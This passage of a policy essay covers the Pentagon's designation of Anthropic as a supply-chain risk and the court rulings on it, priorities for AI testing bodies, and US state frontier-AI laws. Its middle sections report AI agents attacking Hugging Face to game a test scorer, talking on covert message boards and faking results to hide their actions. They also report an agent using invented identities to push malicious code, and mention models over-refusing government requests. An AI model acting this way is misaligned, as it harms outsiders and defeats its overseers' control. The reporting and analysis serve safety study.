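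The designation alarmed Anthropic's customers, and more than 100 businesses contacted the company with questions. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures stayed in force. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the technology's dangers.

### Punishment for speech, or for refusing a contract?

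Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing among other things that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. In such a case, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

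The government answered that the dispute was about a contract. Its lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. They also pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without similar consequences, and that negotiations had continued after his public statements.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including free speech. Lin relied heavily on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael wrote about the company's attitude, ideology and use of the press. She also noted that the restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude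 was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The ultimatum of 24 February is strong evidence for the government's side. Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term, and he did so before Amodei's public refusal and without demanding silence. Lin replies that government lawyers later claimed the company might secretly alter its models regardless of what it had signed, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk. This weakens the security rationale more than it weakens the claim that Hegseth was angry about the contract.

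The breadth of the response is better evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic. In an earlier ruling, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Lin remarked that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Banning every military contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic does not protect the chain of command, and the law Hegseth cited didn't authorize it.

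The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression sided with Anthropic in its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. Supporters of the designation also had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who doesn't know whether a system will refuse an order has a real problem, even if the supplier's motives are good.

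### Two laws and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
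| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free-speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |
| Designation | Set aside | Upheld |

The difference in wording explains much of the outcome. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation of the product. Under this reading, a supplier that openly builds in a safety limit can fall within the same definition as a saboteur, even without bad intent.

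On free speech, the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage".

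Lin found that Anthropic could not use technology to enforce its usage limits or see how the department used Claude. Anthropic cannot change a model once the department has it, but it could train the next one differently. But the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the government's file didn't explain why those tests would miss such a change.

The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In the 2025 incident that the government's lawyers repeatedly raised, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals were a familiar kind of error, in which a model declines requests it should have answered, and were unrelated to surveillance or weapons.

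Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly warns that the government may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

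The first three steps of the argument happened in this case. Hegseth declared a threat, acted before giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and applied a supply-chain law to an American company's openly stated limits. The courts disagree only about whether he did it because of speech. Even if the D.C. majority is right about that, companies have learned that a public argument with the Pentagon over safeguards can end in a security designation, and some will keep quiet.

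The D.C. designation remains in force. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, the government "only had to win once". On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court, arguing in its petition that the majority ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the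 request was publicly known by early December.

### When does persuasion become coercion?

Most government pressure on speech is less public than Hegseth's. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech, and it may be as little as a phone call. American law allows officials to criticize companies and try to persuade them, but not to threaten them into suppressing speech that the government couldn't ban directly.

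The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's top insurance regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. A court should ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. To decide, it can consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, how the company understood the official, and any mention of consequences.

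Lin cited *Vullo* for the point that the government can attack speech through a speaker's business relationships. Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors resembles the alleged pressure on insurers in that case, except that he announced the ban publicly.

The official's power matters a lot for AI testing bodies. If a scientist at the Commerce Department's testing center remarked that a chatbot's jokes about the president were in poor taste, the company could probably ignore him, because the center can't block a release. The same remark would be harder to ignore from someone who can influence export controls, especially after Commerce used an export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

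Proving the effect of such a remark is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's pressure on platforms. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that they had no standing to seek an order against future pressure because they hadn't shown that particular officials were likely to cause particular companies to suppress their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials.

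A chatbot user would have even more difficulty, because the user can't tell from a refusal whether an official, a company rule or the training data caused it. Under *Murthy*, a user without internal documents would probably lose.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

All this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a model writes, which the Supreme Court has not decided. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as the platform's own expression. A developer makes similar choices when it writes a policy for its model and trains the model to follow it. But in a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same protection applies if a company leaves the judgment to an AI tool, so that no person has made the choice.

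In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, in a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that it does. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

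Users' right to receive information may be the better basis for protection. This argument, which Mchangama makes in his essay for FIRE, doesn't require believing that a machine has opinions. If the government ordered every chatbot to stop criticizing the president, the main victims would be the people who wanted to read the criticism. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in its 1965 ruling on communist propaganda.

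Treating everything a model produces as speech would go too far, because an agent also produces text to transfer money or fire a weapon. A court can protect an essay about drone warfare and still let the government regulate the command that launches the drone. Lin didn't have to make that distinction in Anthropic's case, because she found that the government had punished the speech of Amodei and his company, not Claude's.

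### Rules that make abuse harder

The most useful protection against censorship in the name of security is a short list of harms, each defined by both an act and its result, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. In the two Anthropic rulings, the company and the underlying dispute were the same, but the designation failed under the law that requires an adversary and survived under the one that covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. An official who wants to punish a critic will choose the second, broader law. China's list of AI risks is much broader still, placing harm to the "national image" beside terrorism.

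Published criteria also help, because a company can then see what it must do to stop being labeled a threat. Anthropic received a letter with the department's conclusions, but it saw the papers behind the designation only after it had sued. A government can publish its criteria without revealing the details of a weapons test, and it can name the official who decides. It could also publish every request to change a model's outputs, perhaps after a delay.

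The rules should exclude lawful opinion from a security body's work, as Kyle did in Britain. His exclusion would not have helped Anthropic, because it covers what the British institute examines, not how the rest of the government treats a company that criticizes it. Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI and democracy ended up in the US government's file on the company's designation. A better rule would also forbid officials from treating a developer's public statements as evidence of a security risk, unless they are threats or admissions. Executive Order 14319 shows another way an exclusion can fail, since it calls for neutral models but singles out one ideology.

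All of these rules depend on courts to enforce them. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and in April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during an armed conflict. The final ruling came five and a half months later, and a small company could lose its customers in that time.

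Holding a hearing before the penalty takes effect, except in real emergencies, would reduce that damage. The department had time for one here, since it gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Judges should also see the evidence, in private if it is classified, and ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but Lin found nothing in the file showing which ones he had considered. Even a deferential court can learn a good deal by making officials produce their reasons. For example, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models only after it had to defend that claim before a judge.

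## Should misuse and loss of control come first?

A public body that tests advanced AI models should put misuse and loss of control first. A government shouldn't necessarily spend its next pound or dollar on them, because a smaller harm can be much easier to reduce. The case for naming the two dangers explicitly has four premises: the harms are severe and hard to reverse, only states have the secret knowledge and authority to test for some of them, other bodies already deal with bias and content, and a narrow remit survives a change of government.

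### Harms that nobody can reverse

If a bank's software wrongly turns down a loan application, the bank can correct the decision and compensate the applicant. But governments have to act before a pathogen starts to spread, because nobody can call it back afterwards. Releasing a model can be irreversible too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

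It is less clear how likely AI is to cause such a harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons, which is weaker than finding that they would. A novice also needs materials, and Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to judge how much such obstacles still matter. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

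Misuse also includes scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, which are well documented but not catastrophic. Some of these harms are hard to reverse, since a victim can rarely get every copy of an image deleted. The premise therefore supports giving priority to severe misuse, and a testing body's remit should specify how severe the misuse must be. Otherwise the body could spend a year on romance scams and still be within its remit.

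### What only a state can test

To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that information secret. Gekker and colleagues add that AI companies face attacks by foreign states, which no company can handle alone. They want governments to pay for protections that a company couldn't justify commercially, and to adapt security vetting for people who work with sensitive AI capabilities.

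The premise is weaker for loss of control, because recognizing that an agent has broken into another company's servers doesn't require classified knowledge of chemistry. When that happened in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from another private group. They needed the agents' records, and OpenAI decided which ones they could see. A government could pass a law to demand such records, but for now the British institute depends on companies' cooperation, as METR does.

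### Somebody else's job

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) compares a broad AI safety body with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that this agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thinks no single organization could do all of these things well.

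The comparison is fair, but the workplace agency can ignore discrimination only because another US agency handles it. In Britain, Ofcom deals with illegal online content, but a body that took over work on bias would probably lack the AI Security Institute's access to models. Critics of the renaming therefore had a point, and the third premise is true of most content but only partly true of bias.

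### Keeping weapons tests out of party politics

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what AI safety should include. An unnamed attendee told Albergotti that a wide definition would put content moderation, which is inherently political, in the same category as preventing biological weapons, which isn't. AI safety might then become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI".

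Some prominent people who worry about catastrophe also wanted narrower terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, asked for one name for preventing that and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggested that people worried about deepfakes should just say "deepfakes".

Much of what the attendee feared happened in the United States. When Howard Lutnick rewrote the American center's tasks in 2025, he kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, left out bias and removed "safety" from the name. These changes fit the attendee's warning, although nobody can know whether a narrower institute would have avoided them. Even with the narrower list, the center lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments in 2026.

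The premise fits Britain less well. The institute's broad remit survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, and Labour ministers narrowed it seven months later.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always included many subjects. She listed young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers, and said that all had some support in both parties. If she is right, the political difficulty depends on which subjects a remit covers, not how many. No party defends fraud against older people, so a remit could include it with little controversy, whereas people immediately disagree about the ethnic mix in AI-generated pictures.

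A government that wants a remit to last could therefore leave out the subjects that parties fight over. But a party could then get any subject removed, including loss of control, by starting a fight over it.

### Danger without an enemy

A remit for "AI security" may not cover loss of control unless the remit mentions it. Security staff usually look for people who want to do harm and try to deter them, keep them out or catch them. This helps little when a researcher gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent attacks a stranger to finish it, because the researcher meant no harm, nobody broke in, and the threat of punishment won't deter software. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

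The two dangers also need different tests. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: an AI system can undermine human control, it has a tendency to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. A test for misuse doesn't need to measure tendency, because the human attacker supplies the motive. The tester switches off the filters, tells the model to attack something, and sees whether it succeeds. To test for loss of control, the tester has to watch what the model does when nobody has asked for an attack. A body whose remit mentions only misuse could fulfil that remit without ever running the second test.

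Misuse mostly begins when outsiders get access to a model, so it makes sense to test for it shortly before release. Testing only then could miss loss of control, because an agent can cause damage months earlier, while its developer is still training it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already has separate headings for evaluating systems and for assessing the risk of losing control.

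Misuse and loss of control overlap. Someone could deliberately direct an AI system to escape control, which would also be misuse. A filter that stops a criminal from using a model for hacking may also stop the model from hacking on its own initiative.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The first of two incidents in July 2026 began when OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had received impossible tasks without knowing it.

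*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

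The agents were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and were looking on Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. (OpenAI first reported that they were looking for the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.) Of 533 agents already established on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but thought the cheating research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked results, which some agents had inserted to test a way of hiding what they did.

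The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, questioned nine researchers and worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts. But the transcripts were so long that they had AI agents read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made mistakes and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by them. OpenAI also set the dates and could redact unpublished information. METR took no payment, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000 and admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

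About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters turned off. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

### The British institute's 122 runs

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, AI models took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks as settings for hacking tests, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions.

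| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

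Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 21% of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, which left instructions that later agents found and used. The other five models took no unauthorized action in 44 runs, but that isn't very reassuring either. Even if those runs were independent and the models all shared the same true rate, that rate could still be nearly 7%.

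The conditions were also unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters, and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. That mistake explains only part of what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

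The agents didn't break out of the test environment. Still, their unauthorized actions began on 25 July and AISI noticed only on 28 July, when a general security alarm picked up suspicious traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

### How close was this to a catastrophe?

Neither incident meets the strict definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, because people regained control without prohibitive effort or harm. The OpenAI incident probably meets a broader definition that covers agents acting outside their authority in ways people can't readily stop. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but OpenAI has said that its agents compromised more of its own systems afterward, and that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The AISI case is borderline under the broader definition, since the agents were easy to stop once somebody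 noticed them.

The incidents have made part of the International AI Safety Report out of date. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. Most of their examples came from laboratories. In one, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it. But agents still lost track of long tasks. Seven months later, hundreds of agents divided up work among themselves for days and broke into a real company.

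This is still far from a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to escape human control or hurt anyone. To keep going against determined opposition, they would have needed computers and money that people couldn't take away. Wijk and colleagues also didn't examine the most important question here, which is whether the agents would have done something worse if they could.

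Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally saw the attack as "a major warning shot" and that it might be the last. Both incidents can be seen as ordinary engineering failures, since OpenAI let supposedly isolated agents share a software store and AISI left the internet open without anyone watching the runs. Tighter network controls, which AISI is now introducing, would have prevented most of the damage. But two of the best-equipped organizations in the field made these mistakes within the same month, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. AISI itself says that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success.

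The July incidents are strong evidence that capable agents sometimes act outside their authority, but only weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. They provide no evidence about biological weapons.

### When the larger risk can wait

Even a government that accepts all this can't conclude that the largest risk deserves the next unit of money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that harm A is certain and costs 100 units a year. Harm B would cost 50,000 units, and the chance that it happens in a given year is 1%. The expected loss is the probability times the cost:

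Harm A: 1 × 100 = 100 units a year

Harm B: 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 units a year

B is five times as large as A. But if the same effort could either cut A by 10% or cut B's probability from 1% to 0.99%, working on A would save 10 units a year, while working on B would save 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5. The government should then spend the money on A, even though B is the larger risk, because the effort does more there.

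A small change in the assumptions can reverse this. The two savings are equal if B's probability is 2% instead of 1%, if B would cost 100,000 units instead of 50,000, or if the effort removes 2% of B's probability instead of 1%. The table varies only B's probability.

| Yearly probability of B | Expected loss from B | Saved by working on B | Saved by working on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.5 | 10 |
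| 1% | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50 | 10 |

An estimate of harm should account for irreversibility. If B would leave a society unable to recover, 50,000 is too low because it omits everything people could otherwise have gone on to do.

In the example, effort can move freely between A and B, but a weapons tester can't easily become a lending regulator. Suppose a team of testers could save 5 units by working on B but only 1 by working on A, while a regulator's staff could save 10 on A and nothing on B. Together they save 15 units if each works on what it knows, but only 11 if both work on A. The testers should therefore put B first. But if the government has money for one more team of either kind, it should hire regulators, as long as another team would do as much good as the first.

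This is why it is much easier to defend making misuse and loss of control the priority for one public body than for the whole budget. The severity of these risks is only part of the case for giving one body this priority, and the rest is its staff's expertise.

### The people already being hurt

Wang recalls Kamala Harris asking, at the time of Britain's 2023 summit, about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures: "is that not existential for her?" He takes this as a challenge to say whose safety is at stake. Experts who speak of humanity as a whole can forget to ask who is suffering now, and hiring software was discriminating against women and racial minorities long before generative AI became common.

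The abusive partner in Harris's example is misusing an AI system, so the example doesn't count against putting misuse first. A remit would exclude her case only if it set a high threshold for severity, which the first premise seems to require. Excluding such cases is a drawback of the threshold, but a government can reduce it by giving them to the police and saying so in the remit, so that a victim knows where to go.

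The objection is much stronger when a system harms people while working as intended. A hiring program that marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods involves no attacker and no runaway agent, so neither priority covers it. Defenders can reply that another body should deal with it. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar reason for narrowing their 2026 report, saying they wanted to complement a United Nations scientific panel. This reply holds only if the other body has enough staff and can examine the models. A government that narrows a testing body's remit without funding the other work at the same time is cutting that work, so it should fund both.

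### Guessing at probabilities

Another objection is that nobody knows the probability of B. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, and others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. In the table, raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the value of working on B by a hundred. A critic can fairly say that the argument offers little guidance, because it supports either answer depending on which probability one guesses.

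The best reply is that ignorance makes testing more valuable. Suppose officials think that B's probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If they always work on B, they save 0.5 units a year in the first case and 50 in the second, an average of 25.25. If a test could reveal the true figure, they would work on A in the first case and B in the second, and save 30 on average. The test is therefore worth up to 4.75 units a year, not counting any harm it prevents directly.

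Critics may reject the even odds because the large number dominates the average, so anyone can win the argument by inventing a larger one. But the July incidents show that testing can replace some guesses with observations. Before them, people could reasonably doubt that an agent would try to deceive strangers without being told to. Now the dispute is about how often agents will do this and how bad the results can get.

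Uncertainty doesn't justify every precaution. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work and governments that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Testing is a low-risk way to act early, since a government can stop doing it. A law that forbids a whole class of models is much harder to justify when the evidence is weak.

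### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that current security priorities make AI less safe. They write mainly about military AI, but they also criticize AISI's methods.

They begin with how engineers assess a nuclear plant. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from that kind of system. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers then have to show that a particular plant in a particular place stays below the limit. Their file of evidence is called a safety case.

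Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies and safety groups skip the first step. These organizations test what a model can do in general, which can't show that it is safe for any specific use, and they apply terms such as "safety case" to much looser arguments. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of an arms race with China and of existential danger makes speed seem essential. Armed forces then adopt unreliable models that would fail the usual standards, and technologists end up deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

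The argument about speed applies better to people who want to win an arms race than to people who fear loss of control, many of whom would like AI development to slow down. A remit can put dangerous capabilities first without encouraging armies to buy chatbots. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed concerns about models' autonomy as speculative, which was easier to do in 2025, before agents had attacked Hugging Face.

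They are right about thresholds, however. A common engineering scale uses four levels to rate systems that must work when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. At the least demanding level, the system may fail in 1 to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and at the most demanding, in 0.001 to 0.01%. AISI's ten runs out of 122 can't be placed on this scale because they don't measure failures in any defined use. No government has said what failure rate would be tolerable for an agent with internet access.

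Starr's work also gives a reason not to compare harms A and B by expected loss alone. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he associated decisions based automatically on expected losses with autocratic societies. Democracies also consider how a loss is distributed, and may care more about one person disabled for a year than about 365 people disabled for a day each. The calculation can inform decisions about priorities, but voters and their representatives may reasonably give B more or less weight than 500 units.

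AISI's own incident supports this criticism. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. The software maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive had no say in that decision. Ministers could set a limit on the risk that government tests may pose to outsiders, and require AISI to show before each test that the risk will stay below that limit.

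## Which laws and agreements name misuse and loss of control?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers both misuse and loss of control, and all three use the same definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers both, and adds harmful manipulation, which is closer to content moderation. At the US federal level, Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026 deals with models good at hacking, and the accord he signed with six companies on 29 September calls for them to keep their models from breaking into other people's systems. The state laws bind companies, unlike the two federal texts, but their thresholds are so high that a company will usually not have to report that its agent broke into a stranger's network.

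| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | What AI systems say | Threshold | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Not covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes, from different dates |
| EU code of practice | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Harmful manipulation | "Systemic" risk, with no fixed number of deaths | No, but it is one way to meet binding duties |
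| Order of 2 June 2026 | Cyberattacks | No | Not covered | A classified measure of hacking ability | No |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | In effect, through its wording on unintended access | Not covered | None | No |

### California's definition

In the findings of California's SB 53, legislators mention both "malicious uses and malfunctions", and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, after vetoing the stricter SB 1047 the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

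The operative definition is narrower. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
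- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is misuse, and evading control is loss of control. The item on cyberattacks is odder, because it covers only attacks that no human supervises. On a plain reading, a criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals, choosing each target himself, is outside the definition, however much damage he does. Legislators may have thought that existing laws against hacking were enough, but those laws punish the hacker and don't require the AI company to plan for the danger.

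SB 53 also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information a model gives out that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore doesn't have to treat textbook chemistry as a catastrophic risk, which makes it harder to use the law against ordinary scientific speech. Because the other source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't rely on the argument that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from 40 published papers into a working plan. Each fact is public, but the plan isn't available anywhere in similar form, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover it.

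SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation would not count as one, even if the Pentagon used Claude in it.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using models inside the company.

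None of this forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model. The company chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply by following a weak framework. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can be fined. Still, outsiders can hold a company to its published framework, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

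### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusion for public information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a regulatory template shared by the three states.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026).

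Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must publish the audit report but can redact parts of it.

The table combines the texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

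| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened | The same as New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
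| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | The same as New York |
| Annual public summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will anonymize their public summaries. A voter may learn that four incidents happened in a year without learning which companies were responsible. There is a decent argument for withholding details that would help an attacker, but it doesn't justify withholding a company's name once the weakness is gone.

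Each state can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict as its own. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include audits. These provisions have no effect for now, because neither the June order nor the accord requires companies to report incidents. The White House's March 2026 framework is a bigger threat to these laws, since it would stop states from regulating AI development.

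### Four risks in the European code

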